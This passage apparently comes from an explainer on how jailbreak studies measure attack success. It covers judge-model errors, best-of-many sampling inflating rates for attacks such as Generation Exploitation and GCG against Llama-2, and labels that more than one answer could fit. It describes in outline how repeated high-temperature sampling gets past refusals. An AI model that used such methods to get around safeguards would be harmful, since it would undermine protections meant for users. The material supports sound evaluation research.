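The limit therefore applies to an attack study when the judge misjudges at least as many outputs as there are real successes. Wan and colleagues' 1,040 outputs included 48 real successes. OpenAI Moderation misjudged 80 of the outputs, and the formula gives it a factor of 1.04. HarmBench's classifier misjudged 27 and has a factor of 1.8. The most accurate evaluator, GPT-4o with a yes-or-no question and stated criteria, misjudged 17 and has a factor of 2.9. The limit of 2 doesn't apply to that evaluator, but it would still replace only about two thirds of the labels.

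In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, two standard tests of language models, Dorner and colleagues rarely found that using a model as a judge cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half. It did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

The result assumes that each output gets a yes-or-no score, that the labels are correct and come from a random sample of the outputs, and that the method is unbiased whatever errors the judge makes. A slightly weaker limit holds for judges that give graded scores. Researchers who assume instead that a judge errs equally often on two models can share labels between the models and need fewer, but the Llama results show how this can go wrong.

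Random sampling is the easiest assumption for attack studies to drop. In Wan and colleagues' study, only 122 outputs were accepted by at least one evaluator, and these included at least 45 of the 48 successes. If researchers drew half of their labels from the 122 and half from the other 918, then weighted the results by group size, they would need only about a quarter as many labels as with random sampling. They would still have to sample the 918, because even 100 labels from that group with no successes would be compatible with a success rate of up to 3%, or about 27 missed successes.

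### High agreement with a wrong ranking

Dorner and colleagues also explain why a judge that agrees with people most of the time can rank models badly. If a judge agrees with the true scores on a share $r$ of outputs, its estimate of a model's score can be off by up to $1-r$ in either direction. With 85% agreement, one model's score may be 15 points too high and another's 15 points too low. Agreement alone guarantees the right order only if the models' true scores differ by more than 30 points.

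In an extreme case, a judge's errors completely reverse the ranking of the models it grades. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as correct. It therefore gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. When Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama-3-70B, which is right on 79% of MMLU, to grade ten leading models, the ranking was badly disturbed but not fully reversed.

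Attack studies risk overstating their success rate when they use an older model to judge whether a newer classifier or reward model was fooled. Every answer that only the newer model gets right is wrongly counted as a successful attack.

### Rates that measure different things

Even with perfect labels, two success rates aren't comparable if they are defined differently. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. Both figures may be accurate, but they don't show which treatment is better.

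Their main example is a study by Huang and colleagues that introduced the Generation Exploitation attack. The study reported a success rate of 89% for this attack and 31% for GCG against the same Llama-2 model. For each request, Generation Exploitation sampled 8 replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and a scoring model picked the most promising one, while GCG used a single reply. Even a request that the model answers only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

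The 89% therefore estimates how often a request succeeds at least once in many attempts, and the 31% how often it succeeds in one.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 replies under each setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under most settings. But the rate for the best of 49 rose with the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, because higher temperatures spread the successes over more requests. If a model always complies with a fifth of the requests and never with the others, both rates are 20%. If it complies with every request a fifth of the time, the single-reply rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%.

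A fair test compares an attack with repeating the unaltered request the same number of times. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama-2-7B 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. A large comparison by Chu and colleagues reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that much of the attacks' apparent strength came from repetition.

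The choice of requests can also undermine a comparison. The same 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering it breaks no reasonable policy, so it shouldn't count as a success. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two harmless ones. A labeler who records only whether the model complied would count an answer to any of these requests as a success.

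They recommend that researchers first state what they are measuring, including the criterion for success, the range of requests and the attacker's resources. Rates being compared should use the same number of attempts, combined in the same way. Researchers should also check that answering each request would really be harmful, report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack, and correct for those errors if they differ. Much of this has to happen before the experiment, because researchers can seldom recalculate a rate later unless they have saved every reply.

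Wan and colleagues add that studies should report the judge's prompt, version and threshold, and check the judge against a small labeled sample where possible. A small random sample can show how often the judge counts failures as successes, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the judge misses real successes, because at a 5% success rate, 100 labels would include only about five of them.

### Labels when several answers are defensible

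All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. If the labeler rejects a fake news story as an obvious joke and the judge accepts it, the formulas count this as the judge's error. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, object that this is often wrong because a single person may find both answers reasonable, which is indeterminacy rather than label noise. A form that accepts only one answer makes people choose, and the study then treats their choice as the only correct one.

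Such a form loses information that no statistical method can recover. Consider two outputs, each rated by a large group of people:

| What people think | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "harmful" is reasonable | 55% | 40% |
| Both answers are reasonable | 0% | 30% |
| Only "harmless" is reasonable | 45% | 30% |
| Choose "harmful" if forced | 55% | 55% |
| Accept "harmful" as reasonable | 55% | 70% |

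The example assumes that people who accept both answers pick each one half the time. The forced choices are then identical, although the second output is much less clear. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, researchers can use forced choices to work out what people find reasonable only if the instructions specify what to do when more than one answer fits.

The judge must also label these cases, and may label them differently. Suppose 10% of outputs are indeterminate, and people usually call them harmless while the judge calls them harmful. The judge's ASR will be up to 10 points higher than the human one, even if the two differ only in how they label indeterminate outputs. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the difference, but the result would then reflect the labelers' habit of calling indeterminate outputs harmless.

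In tests on 11 rating tasks, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a judge by its agreement with human raters who had to pick a single answer could yield one that performed about 30% worse than the best available. In their main example, on toxic comments, the standard method ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small second to last. Mistral Small came first once the researchers allowed for comments that people could reasonably call either toxic or not.

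The toxicity dataset contains only forced choices, however, so the researchers had to assume what share of people who hadn't chosen "toxic" would also have accepted that label. In an earlier version of their analysis, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was still the better judge if the share was 20% or less, but Mistral Small was better at 30%. The choice of judge can therefore depend on something the labels don't record, though this example doesn't establish which judge is better for toxic comments.

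The simplest proposed remedy is to add a third option, "Maybe", and tell people to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. Alternatively, people can mark every answer they consider reasonable. The judge gets the same options, and the researchers compare how often people and the judge accept each answer. Whoever uses the results then decides how to treat the doubtful cases. A company that filters comments might block them, while a researcher counting successful attacks might leave them out.

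In the earlier version's simulations, collecting three ratings per output instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change the researchers tried. A form with a clear option for doubtful cases did about as well with one rating as an ordinary form did with three.

Wan and colleagues' annotator could mark an output as unsure and return to it, but every output was eventually labeled a success or a failure. Keeping the doubtful cases separate would have given a range instead of a single rate. If, for illustration, 8 of the 48 successes and 12 of the 992 failures could reasonably have been labeled either way, the ASR over both models would be between 3.8% and 5.8%. That range is about 2 points wide, which is more than the 0.8-point difference measured between the two models.
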